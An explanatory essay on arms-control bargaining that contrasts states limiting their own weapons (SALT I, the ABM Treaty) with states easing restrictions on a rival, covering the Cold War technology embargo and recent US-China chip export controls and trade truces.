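# What states trade in AI bargains: limits on their own capabilities or relief from restrictions on a rival

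## What the two kinds of concession are

Governments that compete over a dangerous technology sometimes bargain over it. Each can offer to limit its own capabilities or to ease restrictions it has placed on its rival. The nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union consisted mostly of limits, while the bargains between the United States and China that bear on artificial intelligence (AI) have so far consisted mostly of eased restrictions. It is unclear whether easing restrictions can stabilize the competition or only change its speed.

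In 1972 Washington and Moscow each capped their own missiles, through the SALT I agreement on long-range offensive missiles and the ABM Treaty on the defences against them. In November 2025, by contrast, Washington and Beijing each suspended restrictions on supplies to the other. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China held back new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries. The deal also included tariff cuts, soybean purchases and curbs on chemicals used to make fentanyl. Neither government promised to install fewer chips or train weaker AI models.

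### Limits, denial and relief

A **self-limit** is a state's promise to limit or give up one of its own capabilities, or some use of it. A **capability limit** is a self-limit on how much of something the state may build or hold. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was one. A **use limit** restricts what a state may do with a capability but not how much of it the state may have. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the international ban on blinding lasers, which forbids lasers designed to blind people but does not cap a laser's power.

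**Denial** means restrictions that keep a rival from obtaining an input it needs, such as chips, chipmaking tools, minerals or access to AI models. States usually impose it through **export controls**, laws that require a government licence to sell or supply listed goods, software or services abroad. **Relief** means suspending, easing or removing those restrictions as a concession. A promise to add no further controls is a borderline case because it constrains the officials who write them, but it counts as relief because it doesn't limit the promising state's own chips and models.

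Trades of relief for relief fit awkwardly into older definitions of arms control. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* reserves the term for reciprocal restraint that both sides have agreed to, as opposed to disarmament by force. The 2025 truce was reciprocal and agreed by both sides, but it didn't restrain anyone's weapons. Lamberth and Scharre do count treaties against the spread of weapons as arms control, and those treaties, like restrictions on chips, work by keeping technology out of reach. But the states that go without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty consented by signing it, whereas China has signed no comparable treaty on chips.

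### Who controls which supplies

AI developers need **compute**, the processing power from advanced chips that is used to train and run AI models. A shortage limits how capable a model a country's developers can train and how many people and factories can use it. The research firm Rhodium Group argued in *Back to the Future* (July 2025) that the second limit was arguably the more pressing one for China, because spreading AI through an economy takes enormous amounts of computing even when the models are efficient. Chips are much easier to withhold than ideas about how to build models, because chips are physical goods from a handful of firms, while the ideas are available in published papers.

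Most of those firms are American or work in countries allied or friendly with the United States. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, described Nvidia and AMD as the leading American designers of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures advanced chips for other companies, and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea run their own chip factories. The Dutch firm ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. Washington reaches these foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule, which puts goods made abroad under American jurisdiction if certain American technology, software or equipment went into making them. The rule reaches very far because every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces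 Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal commentary on the 2022 rules. The commentary adds that China then had no homemade substitutes of equal quality. Allies still matter, though. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* recounts that Washington claimed authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

China's strength lies further up the supply chain, in raw materials. It controls exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It also controls exports of graphite and a growing list of rare earths. Beijing passed an export control law in 2020 that closely follows the American model, according to CSIS, and began requiring licences for particular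 minerals in 2023. Such controls can quickly reduce a buyer's supply. After China aimed controls at Japan in January 2026, its exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent over two months and its rare earth shipments by 78 per cent, according to public data cited by CSIS.

The American controls on chips came in three main rounds, all from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. In October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS required licences to send China advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers, and equipment for factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below or comparably advanced memory. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories of that kind faced a presumption of denial. A year later, to close loopholes,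 *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) added a threshold for performance density, roughly a chip's processing power for its size, to stop designers from evading the original limit. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world and covered more types of tool. In December 2024, in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign bodies that suppliers may not serve without a licence.

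These rules dealt mainly with shipments, so a Chinese company could still rent chips that it could not import. **Remote access** means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network, without owning or importing them. BIS (2026) announced a rule against it in November 2026, which took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

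### What a promise costs and what outlasts it

A state that limits itself goes without something it could have had. Denial hurts both sides, because the rival lacks an input and the denying state's own companies lose a customer. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 54 per cent reported losing business to slow licensing. Firms that want faster licences have a reason to answer that way, but there is little doubt that slow licensing loses them business. Relief therefore earns money for companies at home, such as American chip designers and Chinese mineral exporters. The government itself gives up its rival's disadvantage and some of its own leverage.

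A state that lifts restrictions on a rival sometimes gives up even less than that. Rhodium Group separates foundational controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip industry, from transactional ones, which are meant for bargaining. Its example of a transactional control is the restriction on chip-design software that Washington imposed during the trade fight of 2025 and soon withdrew. Lifting such a control only restores what the rival had a few weeks before. A state can also build a missile to trade away, but it must first pay for the missile, whereas the software controls took only letters to the companies concerned. CSIS sees a longer-term problem with the practice. When a government trades away measures it had called essential to national security, allies have less reason to join the next round of controls, and controls without allies are easier to evade.

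The two kinds of promise also require different people to act. To keep a self-limit, a state must restrain its own armed forces, laboratories or companies for as long as the deal lasts, and its rival must find out whether it has done so. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why this is hard: inspections that prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit. For SALT I and the ABM Treaty, each side relied on its own intelligence. Relief is easier to check because the rival can see whether the goods arrive. But officials must keep issuing licences, which they can do slowly. Relief also requires a willing buyer, which cannot be assumed. Rhodium Group points to Chinese energy-efficiency rules of 2024 that technically barred data centres from installing the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to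 comply with American controls.

When a self-limit lapses, each side may build again, but building missiles takes time, so the effect of the limit wears off slowly. When relief ends, the restriction can return in a day, but the goods that crossed the border in the meantime stay there. For the American half of the 2025 truce, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the BIS rule on subsidiaries from 10 November 2025 and scheduled its return from 10 November 2026 for an indefinite period. The government had to act again to continue the relief, and it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). This is different from a **snapback**, a clause that restores lifted restrictions if the other side breaks the deal, because the rule was set to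 return on a fixed date without anyone having to prove a breach.

China's concession was also provisional. The White House described the general licences that Beijing promised as the "de facto removal" of controls dating from 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute in Washington, told VOA in November 2026 that China had only suspended the restrictions specific to the United States. She said its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remained in place. Her reading fits the Chinese notices better, because the suspension in them has an end date.

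How much of the benefit a rival keeps after relief ends depends on the good. Factories use up minerals, though a careful buyer will have stockpiled some. Chips work for years, and models trained on them remain after the chips wear out. Remote access is easier to withdraw, because the hardware never enters the rival's territory. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre that starts to offer Chinese companies computing power above a set threshold may need American authorisation even for chips it has already installed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The effects of a restriction can also outlast it. When Washington cut off chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software firms, and CSIS found that the urgency persisted after the cut-off ended a few weeks later.

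### Stability, the gap and the pace

A bargain can change one aspect of a competition without changing others. **Race stability** means that neither side expects to gain by building faster or fears losing by holding back. **Crisis stability** means that neither side has an incentive to strike first during a confrontation. A single weapon can upset both. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of missile defences, which could provoke a costly arms race and could also tempt a state to attack first, since a defence that would fail against a full attack might still cope with the weakened retaliation of an enemy already hit. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a study of arms control, traces the worry to strategists who objected that a superpower's sensible efforts to protect itself could push its adversary into choices that made both less safe. In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin developed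 the point into a theory of cooperation between enemies. Such cooperation need not mean fewer weapons, and *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper in the journal *Operations Research*, leaves open whether arms control lowers the level of armament at all.

The **gap** is the leader's advantage over the follower, measured in months or as a ratio of compute. The **pace** is how fast either side's capability grows. The two measures of the gap are related by a simple formula. If the leader has *r* times the follower's compute, and the compute of both doubles every *d* months, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

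*d* × log₂ *r* months.

Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and the follower has two, and both double every year. The leader has 5 times as much compute and is about 28 months ahead. If the leader grants relief and the follower buys two extra units, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the lead to about 16 months. If both keep doubling every year after that purchase, the pace is unchanged, and neither side has any new reason to hold back. Suppose instead that the two agree to slow down, so that compute doubles only every two years. The ratio stays at 5, but the lead grows to about 56 months. A follower that measures its lag in months might well refuse such a deal, even though it treats both sides alike. A hotline between the two heads of government could make a crisis safer without changing any of these numbers.

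American officials have described their aims in terms of the gap and the pace. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, addressed the gap in September 2022. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). When BIS issued the controls of December 2024, it named "slowing" China's development of advanced AI as one of its two main objectives, an aim that concerns only one side's pace. Race stability, which would require China to feel safe in holding back, appears in neither statement.

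### Four questions for any bargain

Bargains of both kinds become easier to compare when one asks the same things of each:

1. What did each side give?
2. Could it be taken back?
3. Did anything cap the competition?
4. What happened afterwards to the gap and the pace?

A concession should be measured against what the state would have done anyway. A state that agrees to limit weapons it never planned to build gives up as little as one that lifts a control it imposed last month. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, so a signed limit alone does not show that a state made a sacrifice. Withdrawing a concession legally may not undo its material effects. A government can restore a rule by publishing a notice, but it cannot recall the chips it has already let through.

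A cap here means a limit that binds the state promising it. Relief from restrictions on a rival creates no such limit. The restrictions do limit the rival's capabilities to some extent, but the rival never agreed to them and has every reason to evade them, and relief loosens them.

The gap and the pace are the hardest to establish, because the follower hides what it has and other things change at the same time. In Rhodium Group's account of the chip controls up to mid-2025, Chinese firms had stockpiled memory chips before the rules restricted them, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had obtained parts from TSMC through two little-known companies. As a result, estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could produce in 2025 ranged from 200,000, the figure from sources inside the US government, to 700,000 or more. Nvidia, by the same account, had already shipped over 3.6 million of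 its newest chips that year. China was far behind on either estimate, but the higher figure is three and a half times the lower, which makes it hard to tell how much a particular control, or its removal, changed the gap.

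## SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972: each side limits its own forces

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Interim Agreement, better known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the interceptors and radars designed to shoot those missiles down. Each government obtained limits on the other's forces by accepting limits on its own. Neither agreement changed the restrictions that Western governments then had on exporting advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

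### The ceilings on missiles

SALT I limited launchers, meaning the silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the tubes that hold missiles on submarines. It did not limit the number of warheads. The U.S. Department of State (1972) described each provision in the letter submitting both agreements to Nixon.

Under Article I, neither side could start building fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The United States had 1,054 in service and none under construction. The Soviet Union had about 1,618 by American estimates, including unfinished silos that it could complete. Article II barred both sides from converting silos for light or older missiles to hold modern heavy ones. Only the Soviet Union had a modern heavy missile, the SS-9, so in practice the article capped only the Soviet heavy missile force. The two sides also agreed not to enlarge any silo by more than 10 to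 15 per cent.

Under the submarine ceilings, each side had a baseline number of missile tubes, and every new tube beyond it had to replace an older launcher, such as an ICBM silo of a pre-1964 type. The Soviet Union would have to start dismantling old launchers by the time its 741st tube went to sea trials.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
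| Submarine tubes before any trade-in | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes at most, after trade-ins | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines at most | 44 | 62 |
| All launchers (sum of the first two rows) | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

A trade-in swapped one launcher for another and left the total alone. The Soviet Union therefore kept an advantage of nearly 40 per cent.

SALT I did not cover bombers or the American nuclear forces stationed within reach of Soviet territory. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the United States had a significant lead in both. The agreement also did not cover mobile land-based missiles. The United States announced that it would regard deploying them as inconsistent with the agreement's aims, but the Soviet Union had not agreed to that.

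The most important omission was in Article IV, which allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. According to the State Department's letter, this meant the United States could refit its existing launchers for two new missiles, Minuteman III on land and Poseidon at sea. Both carried MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), warheads that share one missile but can each strike a different target. A country could therefore multiply its warheads without adding launchers.

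### The ceilings on defences

The ABM Treaty was much stricter. Article I prohibited each side from defending its whole national territory or laying the groundwork to do so. Article III allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. This distance was meant to stop two local defences from growing into a regional one, according to the notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

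The negotiators limited radars as carefully as interceptors. The treaty allowed ABM radars around a capital only within six small complexes. A silo field could have two large radars of the most capable type and 18 less capable ones. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, which made them of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

Other articles were meant to stop either side from getting round the numerical limits. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. Article VI barred both sides from upgrading air-defence missiles to stop ballistic missiles. Each side had to dismantle whatever exceeded the limits, so the United States had to dismantle a partly built site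 near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. It could keep the site it was building near Grand Forks in North Dakota, and the Soviet Union could keep its defence of Moscow.

The *Protocol to the Treaty* (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), signed in July 1974 and in force from May 1976, cut the number of ABM sites each side could have from two to one. The United States chose Grand Forks and the Soviet Union chose Moscow. Each could switch sites once if it dismantled the first and gave notice before building the other.

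Each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. A joint commission discussed suspected violations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' notes on the treaty, every Soviet activity the United States questioned there either stopped or proved harmless after further information. That summary is generous, because in the 1980s Moscow spent years defending a large radar near Krasnoyarsk before admitting that it broke the treaty.

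Either side could leave either agreement on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The head of the US delegation had already declared, on 9 May 1972, that the United States would have a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty and later left for other reasons. George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect the following June, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, says his administration thought the treaty hampered defence against terrorists and "rogue" states.

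### How one cap paid for the other

Going into the talks, Moscow worried that American engineers would find a defence good enough to cancel the Soviet ability to retaliate, while Washington worried about the number of Soviet missiles. During the talks, Soviet ICBMs rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, whereas the United States had added no launchers since 1967.

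Nixon needed something to offer, and he chose missile defence. The Chinese arms control scholar Wu Riqiang, in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* (2021), recounts that Lyndon Johnson's administration had announced a limited ABM system in 1967, officially against China, and that residents near the planned sites fiercely opposed it because the interceptors carried nuclear warheads. In March 1969 Nixon made protecting missile silos the main purpose of the system, and the new version was called Safeguard. The historian James Cameron, in *What History Can Teach* (2020), finds that Nixon wanted the money for Safeguard to gain enough leverage to halt the Soviet build-up. The Senate approved the funds in August 1969 by a single vote.

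The Soviet negotiators pressed for a treaty on ABM systems, where the United States had better technology, and for terms on offensive forces that Washington would not accept. The deadlock lasted until 20 May 1971, when the two governments agreed on a framework of a treaty on ABM systems together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement, which covered offensive weapons, could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. Wu summarises the exchange as the United States restricting its defences and the Soviet Union restricting its offensive missiles in return.

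The concessions look different when compared with what each side would otherwise have built. According to Wu, the Soviet Union was adding about 200 missiles a year. At that rate it would have added another thousand in five years, though nobody can say whether it would have kept going. The United States had no plans for more launchers, and Congress did not plan to fund a large missile defence, so Washington mostly gave up weapons it was not going to build. The concession was still worth something to Moscow, which had to consider what American technology might make possible under a later Congress.

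*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by Kissinger's office, listed first among the expected criticisms that the treaty left the country with a "worthless" defence of its missiles and a defence of Washington that no one wanted. The criticism had some merit, since the Safeguard site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, was far more useful in the negotiations than as a missile defence. It became operational in October 1975 and closed in February 1976.

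The unequal launcher totals were harder to defend at home. The administration answered that the United States led in weapons the agreement did not count. Cameron reports that the administration expected to have around 3,200 MIRVs when SALT I expired in 1977, enough to stay ahead in warheads with fewer launchers. Henry Jackson, an influential Democratic senator, was not satisfied. He voted for the agreement but attached a demand that any future treaty give the two sides equal numbers. According to Wu, Nixon also promised him a purge of the government's arms control agency, and by early 1974 only four of its 17 senior officials remained.

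Nixon's National Security Council drew up four negotiating options, one of which would have banned MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, preferred an option without the ban but wanted protection from criticism by supporters of disarmament. According to Wu, he advised Nixon to offer one of the more ambitious options first, and added a demand for on-site inspections because he knew that the Soviet Union would refuse them. It did, and the talks continued without covering MIRVs. The United States had already flight-tested the technology, the Soviet Union was about to, and neither government intended to give it up.

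The reason for having MIRVs had meanwhile weakened. American intelligence could not tell whether a Soviet air-defence system near Leningrad was also a missile defence, and the Pentagon developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm it. The United States later established that it was not a missile defence. The ABM Treaty then ensured that neither side would have a large one, but by that time the American military did not want to give up its new warheads.

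### Safety and advantage

Schelling and Halperin's 1961 theory began from the "recognition of the common interest" between enemies, above all in avoiding a nuclear war that neither wanted. If each side can absorb a first strike and still devastate the attacker, neither gains by striking first. A limit that protects this condition makes both sides safer, even when it constrains them equally and leaves them as hostile as before. A country may then sensibly agree to leave its own cities undefended. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had argued that a rival could always cancel out a defence by adding missiles, for less than the defence cost.

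The same reasoning shows why MIRVs were a serious omission. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in separate silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. Destroying all the silos would take 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. If every missile carries three warheads instead, the attacker can target all the silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The number of launchers is the same, but each side now has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too. Missiles on submarines at sea reduce the danger because they are hard to find, but they don't remove the temptation to attack the silos in a crisis.

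Cameron quotes Schelling's 1985 complaint that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. Negotiators had haggled over numbers of weapons while leaving accuracy, readiness and the number of warheads per target unregulated.

Cameron replies that stability was never Washington's only aim. American leaders also had to persuade allies, West Germany in particular, that the United States would fight a nuclear war on their behalf, and they believed that a technological edge made this promise more credible. Allies who stopped believing it might build their own bombs. The historian John D. Maurer, whose work Cameron draws on, goes further and argues that arms control "is not always a cooperative enterprise". In his view, the Nixon administration capped the number of missiles, where the Soviet Union was gaining fastest, and moved the competition into technology, where Americans expected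 to win. Along with SALT I, the administration backed a new submarine missile (Trident), a new bomber (the B-1) and studies for a new ICBM (the MX). Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, insisted on such improvements, which helped win over conservatives who disliked the agreement.

Both accounts can be right, because each fits a different agreement better. The ABM Treaty is close to what Schelling and Halperin would have designed, since it closed off an entire line of weapons and barred the obvious ways round the limit. SALT I looks much more like the steering Maurer describes. It stopped Soviet silo construction but left open the one area of competition in which the United States was ahead. Kissinger's manoeuvre over inspections is also hard to explain if stability was his main goal.

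### Where the race went

The launcher ceilings held, but both sides added warheads. In October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 2,040 launchers in service for long-range missiles on land and at sea. It had not yet deployed MIRVs, so it could strike only about as many separate targets as it had launchers. At the end of 1987 it had about 2,360 launchers, up about 16 per cent and close to the SALT I total, but they carried some 10,100 warheads, a fivefold increase. American strategic warheads, including those on bombers, roughly doubled from about 6,000 in 1972 to well over 11,000 in the mid-1980s. The American lead in warheads shrank from more than two to one to a small margin.

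It is hard to call this a slower race, because the competition moved from launchers to warheads and accuracy. If Washington meant to steer it towards a lasting American advantage, the plan worked for only a few years. Soviet missiles were bigger, so they had far more room for MIRVs once Soviet engineers had mastered them. Wu gives the payload of the Soviet SS-19 as three times that of Minuteman III and the payload of the SS-18 as seven times. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig's study of the Soviet build-up, treats the growth in ICBM warheads as the centre of the modernisation effort. He notes that SALT I did not constrain MIRVs at all and that its successor, SALT II, did so only moderately.

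American officials began to fear a "window of vulnerability", a period in which accurate Soviet warheads could destroy the Minuteman force on the ground. Podvig's title indicates that he doesn't think the window was ever open, but the fear strengthened the case for the MX. Within a decade, Washington's main argument for buying another missile was the technology it had declined to trade in 1970.

The record on defences is better. For about a decade neither side tried to build a national missile defence, and the United States did not even run the single site it was allowed. Congress might have held the United States to much the same result without a treaty, but the treaty also bound the Soviet Union, which had a working system around Moscow and could otherwise have extended it. Ronald Reagan reopened the subject in 1983 with his Strategic Defense Initiative, and a dispute over which tests the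 treaty permitted helped to prevent a sweeping disarmament deal at the Reykjavik summit of 1986.

The limits on offensive weapons had a weaker legal basis. SALT II, signed in 1979, capped missiles with MIRVs, but Jimmy Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments kept observing the SALT limits for some years as a matter of policy. According to the Arms Control Association, Reagan announced in May 1986 that decisions on American forces would depend on the Soviet threat rather than on SALT standards. Leaving the limits changed little by then, because the growth in forces had long been in warheads.

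Later treaties added a ceiling on warheads and inspections to check it, both of which SALT I lacked. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, halved the SS-18 force and let inspectors count warheads on site, sometimes at short notice. The U.S. Department of State's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) listed 981 deployed missiles and bombers for Russia and 1,225 for the United States as of January 2005, both well under the 1,600 limit. New START took effect in 2011 and cut the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Wu cites two senior American officers who told Congress in 2017 that the treaty's inspections and data exchanges made Russian behaviour easier to predict. New START expired in February 2026.

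### Why such deals are rare

Agreements in which rivals limit their own forces are uncommon, even though two rivals who match each other weapon for weapon end up about where they started, but poorer, and both should prefer to stop. Coe and Vaynman attribute their rarity to the risk that inspections reveal weaknesses as well as cheating. A deal needs a level of openness that exposes cheating without helping an attacker, and for many weapons there may be no such level.

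Missile silos were an unusually easy case because they are large and fixed, and satellites had already found them, so counting them revealed almost nothing new. The Soviet side supplied no figures during SALT I, and the negotiators worked from American data and code names. Wu retells a well-known story in which an American general showed a map of Soviet missile sites at the talks. A Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not cleared to see such information.

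The absence of MIRV limits from SALT I is only limited evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory. Satellites cannot easily count the warheads inside a nose cone, and Moscow refused inspections, as the theory would predict. But Kissinger had asked for inspections in order to be refused. The theory fits later events better, since limits on warheads became possible once the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspectors at its bases.

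China's position fits the theory even better. Wu, who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, studied the Cold War record for lessons for China. He thinks China should overcome its fear of arms control, which he sees as another way to pursue the national interest, like building weapons. Like Maurer, he says its purposes include limiting an opponent's strength and steering competition towards one's own advantages. He also wants China to be more open, for example by publishing the approximate number of its warheads, because the Soviet and American experience convinced him that secrecy leads rivals to assume the worst. In 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have at least 140 ICBMs the following year, but by September 1961 the Soviets had between 10 and 25.

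But Wu rejects American- and Russian-style on-site inspections. China protects its missiles by hiding and moving them, so inspections that revealed their locations would expose them to attack. The old counting rules would not work either, because they count deployed warheads. When Wu wrote, China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so its total would have been close to zero. He advises Beijing to work out its own rules and verification methods before any talks begin, and to plan its new weapons with those talks in mind.

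Wu also doubts that Washington would again limit its missile defences, as it did in 1972. So few Chinese warheads might survive an American first strike that even a small missile defence could stop them, which gives Beijing the same worry that Moscow had in 1969. Nixon addressed that worry by accepting a permanent limit on American defences, but Wu writes that the United States has refused any limit since leaving the ABM Treaty.

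## The Western technology embargo and détente, 1949–1994: denial in the Cold War

When the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles in 1972, the United States and its allies had been refusing for more than twenty years to sell the Soviet bloc computers, machine tools and other goods with military uses. Nixon and Kissinger tried to bargain with relief from some of the West's trade barriers, so the period shows what a superpower would give in return for it.

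The embargo had a military purpose. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and conventional weapons, so in the early 1950s it decided to rely on better technology. That strategy depended on keeping the technology from the Soviet Union.

### How the embargo worked

The allies coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950 and met in Paris. Its members were most of the NATO countries and Japan. No treaty bound them, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the founders had ever put their understanding in writing.

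At first, American aid kept Western Europe in the embargo. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, Washington could cut off aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist states. It never did, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

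CoCom had separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military potential, such as jet engines and computers. They agreed not to sell the most sensitive products without the committee's permission. They could sell a second group up to a fixed quantity, and for a third they only had to monitor how the buyer used the goods and report the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 it was down to 118, and in 1976 it had 149.

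A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception. The committee's members considered these requests every week, and any one of them could veto a sale, though they seldom did. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Yet nearly half of all requests were for American companies, largely because they led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. A government could also overrule the committee by citing its national interest, and governments had done this about a dozen times in 30 years.

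The CIA thought that the system's greatest weakness was its reliance on exporters to report their own sales, since a dishonest company could avoid scrutiny by not applying for a licence. The best-known case came to light in 1987, when American analysts noticed unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules.

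### The attempt to sell relief

Nixon and Kissinger called their approach to Moscow **linkage**. The Soviet Union would get what it wanted in trade only if it was reasonable about strategic arms, Vietnam and the Middle East, according to *The New Balance in Asia*, a chapter of *Three and a Half Powers*.

Washington could offer to ease several kinds of barrier, including the export controls, tariffs on Soviet goods and limits on credit that the Congressional Research Service (1973) discussed. Only export controls are denial in the strict sense, but the trade agreement of October 1972 dealt mainly with tariffs. The United States promised the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation status, meaning the ordinary tariffs that most countries paid. Moscow agreed to settle its debts from the Second World War, and Nixon made the Soviet Union eligible for loans from the US government's Export-Import Bank.

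Nixon could not change the tariffs without Congress, and Congress added a condition. Senator Henry Jackson, who had already demanded equal numbers in any successor to SALT I, and Representative Charles Vanik sponsored an amendment to the trade bill. The Jackson–Vanik amendment withheld normal tariffs and government credits from communist countries that restricted emigration. Jackson's main concern was Soviet Jews. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union* describes the amendment as partly a response to a "diploma tax" that Moscow had imposed in 1972 on educated people who wanted to leave.

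Kissinger and Jackson settled on a compromise in letters dated 18 October 1974, preserved with the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Anticipated Questions and Answers at Presidential Signing of the Trade Bill*. Kissinger wrote that he had Soviet assurances that the authorities would not punish people for applying to leave, would process applications in order and would keep the tax suspended. Jackson replied that he would treat 60,000 visas a year as the minimum standard of compliance. The president could then waive the amendment, but the relief was easy to take back. The waiver would need renewal after 18 months, and Jackson said that Ford had also promised to halt the tariff concession if Moscow acted in bad faith, as JTA's *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson* reported.

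But the Soviet government had signed neither letter. The White House soon announced that the Soviet assurances contained no specific numbers and Ford had agreed only to consider Jackson's guidelines. On 26 October Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, gave Kissinger a letter objecting to the arrangement. Ford signed the trade bill on 3 January 1975, and on 14 January Kissinger announced that Moscow would not put the 1972 trade agreement into force. The Soviet government said the agreement had promised an unconditional end to trade discrimination, and that emigration was a domestic matter.

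Jackson instead blamed the limit on U.S. credit. In JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*, he said Moscow had wanted billions of dollars in credit for Siberian oil and gas. Senator Adlai Stevenson III's separate amendment had capped new Export-Import Bank lending to the Soviet Union at $300 million. Jackson had an obvious interest in blaming someone else's amendment, and Gromyko had objected to the emigration terms before Congress finished work on the credit limit. Still, Moscow did not reject the whole agreement until the limit had passed. The most likely explanation is that it was unwilling to accept public conditions on emigration for so little credit.

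The conditions did not produce the emigration Jackson wanted either, at least at first. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973 and about 13,000 in 1975.

None of these bargains exchanged trade relief for missile limits. SALT I contained no trade terms, and the letters of October 1974 did not mention missiles. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* for 18 October 1972 lists tariff status, wartime debts, export credits and SALT as topics of a meeting with Soviet officials, but records no exchange of one for another. The hope of trade may have made Soviet leaders more agreeable in May 1972, though nobody can say by how much.

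### The grinding machines

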